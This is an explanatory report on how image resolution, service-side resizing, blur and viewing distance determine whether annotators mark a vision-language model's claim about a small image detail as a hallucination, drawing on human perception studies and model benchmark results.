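# Small, distant and blurred image details: how resolution and viewing conditions decide hallucination labels

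## Why the same description can be marked true on one screen and false on another

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about satellite scenes. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical one into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into visual tokens, the units the model processes, each often covering a square patch about 28 to 32 pixels on a side. A connection module converts those tokens into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The language model has learned from its training text that parking lots are full of cars, so it can write a fluent sentence about a car whether or not the image contains one. According to the survey, unclear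 or distorted images make this worse.

Researchers call a claim about an image a hallucination when the image contradicts it or does not support it. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* People, called annotators, still do much of the work of checking a model's claims against an image. A hallucination label is an annotator's mark that a claim is a hallucination.

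Developers use these labels to score models. For the image-caption benchmark *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and then reviewers judge model-written text sentence by sentence. This produced about 104,000 sentences labelled correct or incorrect, 16,800 of them incorrect. By these labels, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences contained a hallucination, compared with 26.6% for the older ShareGPT.

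Hallucination labels are also used to train models. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used labels on 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 photographs in two ways. They trained InstructBLIP directly, making the passages that annotators had marked accurate more likely and the inaccurate ones less likely, and its hallucination rate fell by 41%. They also trained a reward model, which predicts human judgements. When they generated 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored best, the rate fell by 55%. Given an image, a question and an answer, a reward model typically returns a single number, which *MSRL* (2026) defines as a reflection of human preference. Many teams now collect comparisons between two answers instead of labels on single claims. Reducing hallucination is a central goal of that data too, according to *Toward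 Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), while *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that such comparisons are expensive and can disagree with each other. Wrong labels in any of these datasets affect what a model learns as well as the statistics calculated from them.

### A white car in an aerial photo

Suppose a vision-language model receives an aerial photo of a parking lot, 8000 pixels wide and 6000 high, in which one car is 20 pixels across. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) uses nearly the same photo to show what commercial services do to small details. The model's answer includes "there is a white car". Is that claim a hallucination?

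An object's pixels on target are the number of pixels it spans across its shorter side. This number depends on the version of the image. The car has 20 in the original file. Anthropic's service shrinks images above its size limits, so Claude receives a smaller copy in which the car has about 6. The annotation page also shrinks the photo. If it fits the photo into a window about 1,200 pixels wide, the car has about 3 pixels on target in the default view, before any zooming.

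So there are four things with which someone could compare the claim.

| Compared with | Pixels on target | The question |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | none, it is the car itself | Was a white car standing there? |
| The original file | 20 | Does the stored image show one? |
| The annotator's view | about 3 by default, 20 at full zoom | Can this person make one out on this page? |
| The model input (the pixels the model receives after all resizing, tiling and cropping) | about 6 | Did those pixels give evidence of one? |

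These questions can have different answers for the same sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that this is true of hallucination verdicts in general. They say every verdict depends on a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines which part of that world the model can observe, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. A claim can be judged true, false or unknown only once all three are set. In their example, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions may call it correct. With photographs, people often don't specify the view, and the annotator relies on whatever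 the page shows.

Changing an image's resolution doesn't change the facts of the scene, but it does change how much a viewer can establish about them. Liu, Gangal and colleagues use chess as an example of facts staying the same across formats. A model can receive the same position as a diagram, as a diagram with the full list of moves, or as written commentary, and the pieces are on the same squares in each case. Likewise, resizing a photo doesn't change whether the car was white when the photo was taken. In this report, a claim is supported if a stated version of the image gives enough evidence for it, whether or not the claim is true of the scene. "There is a white car" might be true but unsupported by the default view. It might also be supported but false, if sunlight on the roof made a silver car look white.

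When an annotator cannot tell what the 3-pixel speck is, a factual claim about it counts against the model in two published datasets but not in a third. Mickus and colleagues instruct annotators to mark a factual claim as a hallucination if the image cannot verify it, although hedged wording such as "it looks like" is exempt. Saito and colleagues label such sentences "unknown", with an object "too small to recognize" as their example, and leave them out of the scoring. Gunjal and colleagues also let annotators answer "Unsure", but they merged those sentences into the inaccurate class when preparing data for the reward model.

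### Why enlarging a small copy restores nothing

Downsampling means shrinking an image to fewer pixels. When the annotation page shrinks the photo from 8,000 pixels across to 1,200, each new pixel is roughly the average of a block of about 44 old ones. The original pixels can't be recovered from that average, because two black pixels and two white ones can give the same grey as four grey ones. A square 20 pixels on a side contains 400 pixels in the file, about 36 in the model input and about 9 in the default view, and the ones along the edge mix car with asphalt.

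Stretching the small copy back to its old size fills the gaps with values computed from the pixels that remain. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, describe the loss from downsampling as irreversible, and they use enlargement in their experiments precisely because it changes the pixel count and adds no information relevant to the task. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, prove a general version. Write $X$ for the original file, $R(X)$ for the shrunken copy, $\eta$ for any later processing of that copy, and $Y$ for the facts about the objects one is looking for. Then

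$$I(Y;\,\eta(R(X))) \le I(Y;\,R(X)),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells about another. The inequality holds because $\eta$ has only the shrunken copy to work on. It covers AI upscalers too: the crisp windscreen that such a tool may paint in comes from its training images and tells nobody anything further about this car.

A crop from the original file is not subject to the limit, because it comes from $X$ rather than $R(X)$. Zooming on an annotation page restores all 20 pixels only if the page loads them from that file. If the page stretches the picture it has already shrunk, the annotator sees a larger blur.

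Enlarging an image adds no information, but it can still change an answer. Several of the models that Schild and de Melo tested became more accurate when the researchers enlarged the images by half, then less accurate at larger factors. Shi and colleagues explain such gains by the limits on what a viewer can process, since a detail that covers more visual tokens may be easier for a model to use. People probably have a similar experience when they magnify a speck. A label that changes after enlargement therefore doesn't prove that the first label was careless.

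### Two ways to get the label wrong

An annotator who leaves the page at its default view may see only a pale dot where there is a car, and mark a correct claim as a hallucination. Similar mistakes have been found in POPE, a widely used benchmark that asks models whether a named object is in an image and takes its answers from older annotations of everyday photographs. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked its 500 images for *RePOPE*, with two people agreeing on each answer. They found that 1.7% of the official "no" answers were wrong, in some cases because the original annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass. *DASH* (2025) shows four more POPE images where the official answer is "no" but the object is present, marked by a red box. A model that correctly answered "yes" to any of these questions would have counted as hallucinating under the old labels.

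These cases show that annotators miss faint objects, but we can't tell how much the display contributed because neither paper reports what screen or zoom the original annotators had. Wrong "yes" answers were a larger problem than missed objects. They made up 9.3% of all "yes" answers, mostly because of look-alikes such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. All the corrections together moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth among 17 models on the benchmark's main measure.

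The opposite mistake happens when a diligent annotator zooms in until the car has its full 20 pixels, sees that it is white, and approves the claim, even though the model received only about 6 pixels of the car. The model may have had good evidence for a pale patch but none for a car, and filled in the rest from what parking lots usually contain. White is a common colour for cars, so such a guess is right fairly often, and the annotator then credits the model with perceiving something it did not.

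*MIRAGE* (2026) gives a sense of how often models answer like this, using an extreme case with no image at all. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six visual benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept roughly 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. For every model on every benchmark, including the images raised accuracy by less than the model had scored without them. Benchmark questions probably invite more guessing than requests to describe a photo, so the figure should not be applied to captions. But the result shows that a correct answer about an image is weak evidence that the model got it from the image.

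Vohra and Xu asked models from several vendors 601 questions about small details in large photos, always with the option of answering that the image did not show enough detail. They then selected the questions that a model failed to answer correctly from the whole photo but got right from enlarged pieces of it, since shrinking the photo had most likely destroyed the detail in these cases. The Claude and Gemini models they tested said the image lacked detail in about half of these cases. In the rest, Gemini always gave a wrong answer with high confidence (43 to 48% of all the selected cases). Claude mostly stated low confidence when it answered wrongly, and gave wrong answers with high confidence in only 5 to 9% of all the selected cases. This selection leaves out lucky guesses, which a diligent annotator would approve, because it includes only questions the model failed to answer correctly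 from the whole photo.

Making every annotator zoom in fully can prevent the first mistake, but it makes the second more likely. Whether the second is a mistake depends on which of the four comparisons should count. Someone who only wants to know whether captions are true of the photo has no reason to mind a lucky guess, but someone who trains a model on the labels does.

### Which claims and which images are affected

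"There is a white car" makes two claims, that an object is present and that it has a certain colour. A description can also make a claim about text, such as that a van's roof reads "TAXI". Mickus and colleagues classify the corresponding errors separately as invention, mischaracterization and misread text. This distinction is useful for small details because the three kinds of claim need different amounts of evidence. When an image is shrunk, a patch of colour can remain visible after the car's outline is lost, and lettering may disappear while the van is still obviously a van. An annotator who has to give the whole sentence one label cannot record that the colour was visible and the object was not.

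Poor visibility also has several causes, and the remedies differ:

- Few pixels: the file holds the detail, but the copy on the screen or in the model input does not. Opening the original at full size fixes this.
- Blur: poor focus, camera shake or heavy compression has smeared the detail in the file itself. Here a high pixel count misleads. A car 200 pixels across whose edges smear over 50 pixels offers roughly as much detail as a sharp one a few pixels across, and zooming does not help.
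- Distance: from twice the height, the same camera puts half as many pixels across the car, and haze may take away contrast besides. No version of the file has more to offer, and only a closer photo would.

The three often occur together. A quick test is to open the original file at full size. If the detail appears, the problem was the viewing conditions; if it doesn't, the problem is the photo itself.

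Some disagreements look similar but have little to do with visibility. Neuhaus and Hein found images in which everyone could see the object but could disagree about what to call it, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear" or an airport vehicle is a "car". They set such cases aside as ambiguous, 13.8% of the "yes" questions and 4.3% of the "no" questions. Settling these disputes takes a written definition, not more pixels or a larger monitor.

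Higher resolution doesn't reveal the part of an object that is hidden behind another. In one of the re-checked images, a tennis player stands in front of the chairs that the question is about. The part that still shows can be small, though. In another image, only a thin stripe of carrot is visible in a helping of coleslaw, and an annotator could miss it because most of the carrot is hidden or because the stripe is too small to make out.

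## How many pixels a person needs to recognise an object, a colour or a word

Whether a stripe of carrot or a distant car is too small to make out rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose many people look at copies of an aerial photo in which a car spans anything from 1 to 30 pixels, and each person names what they see. If we plot the share who say "car" against its size, we get an S-shaped curve. It stays close to zero for the smallest copies, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. The threshold size is the size at which the curve crosses 50%. (This works when people have to name the object. With yes-or-no questions, guessing alone can produce 50%, so researchers have to correct for it.)

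Labels are least stable near the threshold size. If each annotator independently has a chance $p$ of making out the car, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That is 96% when $p$ is 0.98 and 82% when $p$ is 0.9, but only 50% when $p$ is 0.5. Adding a third annotator to break ties doesn't help when $p$ is 0.5, because the majority is still equally likely to go either way. So when two careful people disagree about a speck, its size may be the most likely explanation.

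### The Johnson criteria

John Johnson, who worked on military night-vision equipment, published the best-known threshold sizes in 1958. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes his method. Observers looked at vehicles and other military targets through electro-optical viewers, and Johnson increased the distance until they could barely do a given task, such as telling a tank from a truck. He also put a pattern of bars in the same field of view and made the bars finer until observers could only just separate them. He then counted how many of these line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar, also called a cycle) fit across the target's shorter side.

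A line pair needs at least two pixels, so doubling Johnson's numbers gives pixels on target, although Leachtenauer calls this kind of conversion a crude approximation. To get success rates at other sizes, one can use a formula that Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, introduced in 1974. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give it as

$$P=\frac{(N/N_{50})^{E}}{1+(N/N_{50})^{E}},\qquad E=2.7+0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}},$$

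where $N$ is the number of line pairs across the target and $N_{50}$ is the number needed for 50% success. The last three columns apply the formula to the white car in the original file, the model input and the default view.

| Task | Line pairs for 50% | Pixels for 50% | Car at 20 pixels | Car at 6 pixels | Car at 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 | over 99% | 99% | 82% |
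| Orientation: which way it points | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 2.8 | over 99% | 96% | 56% |
| Recognition: what class of object it is | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 | 98% | 28% | 5% |
| Identification: which member of the class | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 12.8 | 84% | 9% | 2% |

"There is a car" is a claim at the recognition level, because the viewer has to tell a car from a van or a skip. By these figures, most people would notice something at 3 pixels, but only about one in twenty could say it was a car. Recognition rises steeply in the middle of the curve, from 39% at 7 pixels to 60% at 9, and reaches 90% at 14.

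These percentages are rough. Sjaardema and colleagues write that Johnson knew his numbers would change with the viewing angle and the optics, and that nobody at first expected people outside his branch to use them. They complain that engineers now remember the pixel rule but forget its conditions.

Viewing angle is one such condition, and it matters a great deal for aerial photos. Leachtenauer compared later experiments in which people had to identify vehicles, and converted the results to a 50% success rate. With side or oblique views, people needed about 3 to 13 lines across the vehicle's shorter side (a line is half a line pair, so roughly a pixel). With views from above, they needed 11 to 26. An outline is often enough to identify a vehicle from the side, but many vehicles look like rectangles from above, so people have to use details inside the outline. The table may therefore understate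 how many pixels a person needs for our car.

Leachtenauer argues that the size of the whole object matters less than the size of the feature that distinguishes it from the alternatives. That feature has to span at least one line, and sometimes two. In a study of 16 military aircraft seen from above, identification required between 3 and 44 lines, depending on how much each aircraft resembled the others. The number of pixels needed to recognise a car therefore depends on what it has to be distinguished from. A few pixels can separate a car from empty asphalt, but separating it from a small van may require enough to show where the windscreen ends and the bonnet begins.

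The criteria also assume good contrast and leave out clutter. *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter* simulated the coarse vision of a retinal implant and tested how well 70 online participants recognised objects. On a plain background, the median recognition rate was 100% at 480 by 480 pixels and 50% at 20 by 20. Adding background clutter at the lower resolution reduced the rate to 30%, and more clutter reduced it to 10%. Backgrounds don't always have the effect one would expect, though. Sjaardema and colleagues mention a 1970 experiment in which people identified vehicles more easily against foliage than against sand. A grey car on dark asphalt could need more pixels than a white one.

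### Tiny pictures and the help of context

People can recognise scenes in very small pictures if they see the whole scene. For *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman had six people sort 585 colour photos into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, coasts and highways, at resolutions from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels. At 32 by 32, participants got more than 80% right, 7% below their score at full resolution. Six other people did the task in greyscale and needed about 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers enlarged the tiny pictures smoothly on screen, because visible blocks make recognition harder.

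Torralba and colleagues also asked four people whether there was a car in photos shrunk to 32 pixels along the shorter side. The participants missed only about 10% of the cars. When people outlined and named objects in 32-by-32-pixel pictures, they got more than 80% of the names right. But when the researchers cut out some of the smallest correctly named objects and showed them alone, nobody could recognise them. *How many pixels make an object* (2011) describes a similar case from Torralba's *How many pixels make an image?* (2009), in which an observer correctly labelled a bathroom sink only about 8 by 4 pixels.

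In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) measured how much the surroundings help people recognise part of a small image. Eleven people chose among 21 labels for an outlined region in pictures whose longer side was 32 pixels. They saw the region alone, the picture with the region blanked out, or the whole picture.

| What people saw | Correct, 32-pixel pictures |
|---|---|
| The object alone | 66% |
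| The surroundings alone | 67% |
| Both | 89% |

So people named an object about as well with its pixels blanked out as they did from its pixels alone. At the original size of about 320 pixels, people named 96% of objects from the object alone, and the surroundings added only 2 points. The 67% for blanked objects is probably somewhat too high, because the blanked region kept its shape and a list of 21 labels makes guessing easier than an open question does.

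Someone who calls a speck in a parking lot a car is usually both seeing and inferring, and Bayes' rule can separate the two contributions. The odds that the speck is a car equal the odds before looking at it, multiplied by how much more likely those pixels are if it is a car than if it is something else. Suppose the pixels are three times as likely if it is a car. In a parking space where the odds were already 4 to 1, they become 12 to 1, or 92%. On a rooftop where they were 1 to 20, they become 3 to 20, or 13%. A viewer will confidently say "car" in the parking space but not on the rooftop, even though the pixels contribute the same factor of three in both places.

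The surroundings are part of the image, so an annotator who uses them is using real evidence. But they are much better evidence that a parking lot contains cars than that this particular space does, and they give almost no evidence about the car's colour. A simple way to check a label is to cover the speck and ask another person what is there, as in the blanked condition of Parikh and colleagues. If they also say "a car", the speck may have contributed little to the label. Context can also mislead. In one well-known demonstration, viewers of a blurred street scene confidently describe buildings that the sharp version shows to be pieces of furniture.

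Prior knowledge helps people recognise things that are smaller or more blurred. Loftus and Harley (2005), in *Why is it easier to identify someone close than far away?*, showed 24 people photos of celebrities that gradually grew larger or sharper until they recognised the face. Participants had seen the names of half the celebrities in a list a few minutes earlier, and they recognised those faces when the picture was about 25% smaller or about 23% more blurred. An annotator who has just read "there is a white car" has had a similar hint. If the same ratio held for cars, the recognition threshold would fall from 8 pixels to about 6, which is the size of the car in the model input.

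A related experiment is relevant to annotators who zoom in and then judge what was visible before zooming. Participants saw a clear photo of a person, then watched a degraded version improve and indicated when they would have recognised the person without the clear photo. They chose a size about 11% smaller than people who had not seen the clear photo needed to recognise the faces. This effect is uncertain because the margin of error is about 10 points, and it was even less clear for blur.

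### Where recognition collapses

The Johnson curve is smooth because it averages over many targets and observers. For a single image, recognition can fall much more abruptly. Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of photographs that people could still recognise, with thousands of online participants, according to Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* explains that they kept cropping a photo or lowering its resolution until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. The last version that people could reliably name is a minimal recognisable image. Its recognition rate was on average 71 percentage points higher than that of the next smaller or lower-resolution version. On the Johnson curve, shrinking a target by a fifth, from 10 pixels to 8, produces a drop of only 19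 points.

The computer vision systems of the time lost only 14 points on the same pairs. Ullman and colleagues had chosen the pairs at the limit of human recognition, and a machine's limit could be different, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the systems were better at recognising small images.

Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, tested ten of these minimal images, in greyscale and about 15 samples across on average. Participants recognised 69% of them with unlimited time, and did much worse after a brief glimpse. With unlimited time, they also recognised 93% of slightly larger or finer versions and 100% of whole objects at 50 by 50 samples. Recognition of the minimal images varied a lot even at similar resolutions, from 83% for a piece of a car to 54% for a ship and 46% for a suit. A minimum pixel count can therefore identify suspect labels, but it can't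 settle whether a particular detail was recognisable, because that depends on whether the features that identify the object, such as a car's windscreen, are still visible.

### Colour

When a car's outline is no longer recognisable, its apparent colour is reliable only if some pixels lie wholly inside the car. If a white car has a brightness of 230 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the asphalt has 80, a pixel that is half car and half asphalt has a brightness of 155. A grey car that fills the pixel could produce the same value.

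Pixels that mix the car's colour with the background matter more when the car is small. If we treat the car as a square that sits half a pixel off the grid in both directions, which is an unlucky position, then at 20 pixels across it touches 441 pixels, and 361 of them (82%) contain only car. At 6 pixels across, 25 out of 49 contain only car, or about half, and at 3 pixels across, only 4 out of 16 do. An annotator looking at the default view could thus have reasonable evidence for "something white" and almost none for "a car". But if the object were only one pixel across, there might be no pixel that contains only the object, and its colour would be as doubtful as its shape.

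JPEG files can lose additional colour detail. Under a common setting, a JPEG stores brightness for every pixel but colour only once for each block of two by two pixels. A 20-pixel car then has 10 colour samples across it, a 6-pixel car has 3, and a 3-pixel car has 1.5. This makes little difference for a white car on grey asphalt, because both have little colour and they differ mainly in brightness. A small red car on the same asphalt may fade to a dull brown, and a white car beside a lawn may pick up a green tint. Telling white from silver depends on the light and the exposure, and additional pixels may not help.

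### Text

For text, the useful measure is letter height in pixels. Leachtenauer tested the kind of letters used on opticians' charts, whose strokes are a fifth as wide as the letter. People needed about one line per stroke, or five lines per letter. In an earlier experiment he describes, performance on letters and numbers kept improving up to 16 lines. By his conversion, people would be able to read half the letters at about 2.4 lines in his own test and 7.6 in the earlier one.

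Some letters are much harder to recognise than others. Participants in Leachtenauer's test made 9 errors on L and 106 on N. They confused F with P 60 times but never with T, because a P differs from an F by only one short stroke.

Take the claim that a van's roof reads "TAXI". If the car in the aerial photo is 1.8 metres wide and spans 20 pixels, each pixel in the original file covers 9 centimetres. Letters five pixels high would have to be 45 centimetres tall on the roof, and letters 16 pixels high would have to be over 1.4 metres tall. In the default view, where a pixel covers 60 centimetres, even five pixels would take letters 3 metres tall. Ordinary lettering would be unreadable even in the original file. (Models have a minimum letter height of their own.)

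Context also helps people read words. Someone who can make out the T and the X may correctly guess "TAXI", but each character on a licence plate has to be legible by itself.

### Blur and distance

Loftus and Harley explain the effect of distance as a loss of fine detail. The eye cannot resolve patterns finer than a certain number of line pairs per degree of the visual field, which they call $F$. A face covers about one degree at 13 metres. At a distance of $D$ metres, the finest visible pattern therefore has about

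$$f = \frac{13\,F}{D}$$

line pairs across the height of the face. With $F=30$, that is 30 line pairs at 13 metres, 7.5 at 52 metres and 3 at 130 metres. The small features disappear first, and then progressively larger ones.

If this account is correct, a large picture with the right amount of blur should be as hard to recognise as a small sharp one. Loftus and Harley first had 24 people match a small face on a distant monitor with one of 41 blurred versions on a near one. The blur they chose increased in proportion to the simulated distance, as the formula predicts. In the celebrity experiments, the recognition curves for shrunken and blurred faces lined up almost perfectly once the researchers converted distance into blur. On average, people recognised 75% of the faces at a simulated 10 metres and 25% at 23 metres. The value of $F$ was about 42 for matching and 25 to 31 for recognising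 celebrities, so the formula doesn't give one limit for every kind of detail.

The research grew out of a murder trial in Fairbanks, Alaska, in which a witness identified the attackers from about 137 metres away. Even with $F=42$, the formula gives only 4 line pairs for a face at that distance, about as many as a sharp picture 8 pixels high can hold. The jury still convicted, and some jurors later said they had paced off a distance outside and found they could recognise one another, but they already knew each other.

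Loftus and Harley's work also shows that viewing an image from far away differs from viewing one with few pixels. They put the monitor for small faces 2.4 metres away to make the faces look small without discarding visible pixels. A person who sits too far from a screen can lean in to recover the detail, but leaning in doesn't help if the page has already shrunk the image.

Line pairs also measure how little detail a large blurred object can show. If a car is 200 pixels across and blur has removed every pattern with a line pair narrower than 50 pixels, only 4 line pairs fit across it, the same as for a sharp car 8 pixels wide. The sharp 20-pixel car in the aerial photo can have up to 10. By the Johnson formula, about half of viewers would recognise the blurred car and 98% the small one, even though a square 200 pixels wide contains a hundred times as many pixels as one 20 pixels wide.

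If a crop looks the same after being shrunk to a quarter of its size and enlarged again, the file has this problem, because the extra pixels held little detail. Zooming in on an object in such a file can even make it harder to recognise. In *Physically blurred faces are more recognizable at a distance*, 12 people tried to name celebrities through a sheet that blurred the screen, and they did better from 1 metre than from 35 centimetres.

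## Working out what detail reached the model

A vision-language model works from its own copy of a photo, which often has fewer pixels than the file. For most commercial services, we can calculate how large an object will be in that copy before sending anything:

1. Find the service's resizing rule for the model and setting in use.
2. Divide the width of the resized image by the width of the original file. This is the scale factor.
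3. Multiply the object's pixels on target in the file by the scale factor.
4. Divide the result by the side of one visual token.

Shi and colleagues write the whole calculation as

$$S = \frac{m\,s}{t}.$$

$m$ is the object's size in pixels in the original file, and $s$ is the combined scale factor of all resizes by the sender or the service. Each visual token is $t$ pixels on a side, so $S$ is the number of tokens the object spans per side. For an object $w$ pixels wide and $h$ high, Shi and colleagues set $m$ to $\sqrt{wh}$. If we treat the car in the aerial photo as a square, $m$ is 20. A longer car of 20 by 45 pixels has an $m$ of 30, so using the shorter side is the cautious choice.

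### The car in five services

According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, for Claude 4.7 and later models the service shrinks an image until neither side exceeds 2,576 pixels and the image fits into 4,784 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels. For an 8000 by 6000 photo, the token limit is the stricter one. If all 4,784 tokens were full, the resized photo would be about 2,236 pixels wide. But a partly filled token counts as a whole one, so the code in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* produces a slightly smaller image, 2212 by 1659. The scale factor is 2212/8000, or 0.277, so the car spans 5.5 pixels and $S$ is 0.20. The car covers about a twenty-fifth of the area of one token.

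| Model and setting | Image the model receives | Car, in pixels | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1270 × 952 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | none, the service rejects the photo | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1824 × 1368 | 4.6 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 to 2,600 wide (estimate) | about 6 | 0.10 |
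| Qwen3.8-27B, as hosted | about 4,700 wide | about 12 | 0.37 |

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives images at full size, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches, including the aerial photo, which needs 47,000 (250 × 188). The "high" setting can preserve less detail than the default because it shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches. The "low" setting fits them into 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves 1.3 pixels for the car.

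These rules differ between models. GPT-5.4's default setting shrinks the photo until the car has 4.6 pixels, GPT-5.5's leaves about 9, and GPT-6 Astra's returns an error. So readers can't work out what the model received from "sent to GPT at default settings" alone. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* does the calculation for a chosen model and setting, and warns if the service would reject the image.

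Gemini requires an estimate because Google's *Media resolution* page gives a default maximum of 1,120 tokens per image but doesn't state how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu found that an image with the proportions of our photo becomes a grid of 38 by 28 tokens, whatever its size. For services like this, Shi and colleagues use $S = mg/\ell$, where $g$ is the number of tokens along the longer side and $\ell$ is the number of original pixels along that side. For our photo, $S$ is 20 × 38/8000, or about 0.10.

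This number understates the detail that reaches Gemini. Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token tall on a small image and 0.06 of a token tall on a large one, so each token must carry more detail when the image is large. Vohra and Xu inferred from the text it could read that the model behaves as if the service shrinks large images to a fixed width, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the default setting. The true width may be smaller, because their reference point was close to the smallest text they tested.

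Upload limits can cause further loss of detail before the service resizes an image. Anthropic accepts images up to 8,000 pixels on a side, so the aerial photo only just fits. It also caps each image at 10 MB after base64 encoding, which makes a file about a third larger, so someone with a 12 MB photo has to compress or shrink it first. Requests with more than 20 images have a stricter size limit, and Anthropic advises keeping each side of those images to 3,000 pixels or less. A script that sends photos in large batches may therefore shrink them without the annotation team knowing.

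### How many pixels a model needs

According to the Johnson figures, half of viewers can name a vehicle at about 8 pixels. Vohra and Xu measured models' thresholds for text with a test similar to an optician's chart. They printed random five-character codes on a small white label on a plain grey canvas. They used ten letter heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, and four canvas sizes, with 20 codes for each combination. A thick red ring marked the label, so the models didn't have to search for it. The codes used 22 characters with no look-alikes such as O and 0, which made a lucky guess very unlikely.

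The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half the codes exactly right at its default setting.

| Model | 1024 × 768 | 2048 × 1536 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
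| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The last column applies to the claim that a van's roof reads "TAXI". At 9 centimetres per pixel, Sonnet would need letters about 1.1 metres tall to read the roof, and Haiku would need about 1.3 metres. Any ordinary roof lettering that either model reports from the whole photo is almost certainly a guess.

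Shrinking explains much of the increase from left to right. Vohra and Xu checked this by also applying Claude's older limits, which keep 1.74 times fewer pixels per side on the two largest canvases. If only shrinking mattered, the threshold sizes should grow by the same factor. On the largest canvas, they grew by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. But on the 4096-pixel canvas, the factor was only about 1.55. Qwen's threshold also rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three canvases that its host doesn't shrink. A larger image seems to make small text harder for some models to read even when they receive every pixel.

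For objects, Shi and colleagues gave models an example of a symbol and asked for the position of every copy in an image. The $S$ at which models found half of the copies ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. Newer models need a lower $S$. With the same number of tokens per image, Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76 to find 90% of the copies, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. Finding a drawn symbol differs from recognising a car from above, so these values don't transfer exactly, but the car's values of 0.10 on Gemini and 0.20 on Claude are low compared with any of them.

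Shi and colleagues recommend an $S$ of at least 1.5, which is above the halfway point of every model they tested. For Claude, the car would have to be 42 pixels wide in the model input, so someone would have to cut out a piece of the photo no more than about 920 pixels on a side and enlarge it 2.1 times. That is cheap for one known car. To show the whole photo at that scale takes at least

$$\frac{WH}{m^2}\,S^2 = \frac{8000\times 6000}{20^2}\times 1.5^2 = 270{,}000$$

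visual tokens, where $W$ and $H$ are the photo's width and height. Sent whole, it costs 4,740. Few people will pay 57 times as much for every image, so most descriptions of large photos probably rest on small copies.

### Tiles and zooming on real photos

Vohra and Xu took their 601 multiple-choice questions about real photos from three public benchmarks, which cover everyday scenes, satellite and aerial images, and monitoring cameras. The researchers compared several ways of sending each photo:

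- Whole: the original file at the default setting.
- Tiles: a shrunken overview followed by four or nine overlapping pieces cut from the original file.
- Two-step zoom: the model first names the region it needs, then receives an overview and that region, cut from the original file.

Splitting the aerial photo into nine tiles would raise the car from 5.5 to about 15 pixels on Claude. A two-step zoom could use a crop as narrow as 800 pixels, which would keep the car at its full 20 pixels.

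| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. The gain was largest on the satellite and aerial questions, where Sonnet went from 60.0% to 80.8%. The two-step zoom did about as well with roughly 40% of the image tokens. However, it depends on the model choosing the right part of the photo. Flash-Lite returned a usable region for only 87% of the questions and received the whole photo again for the rest.

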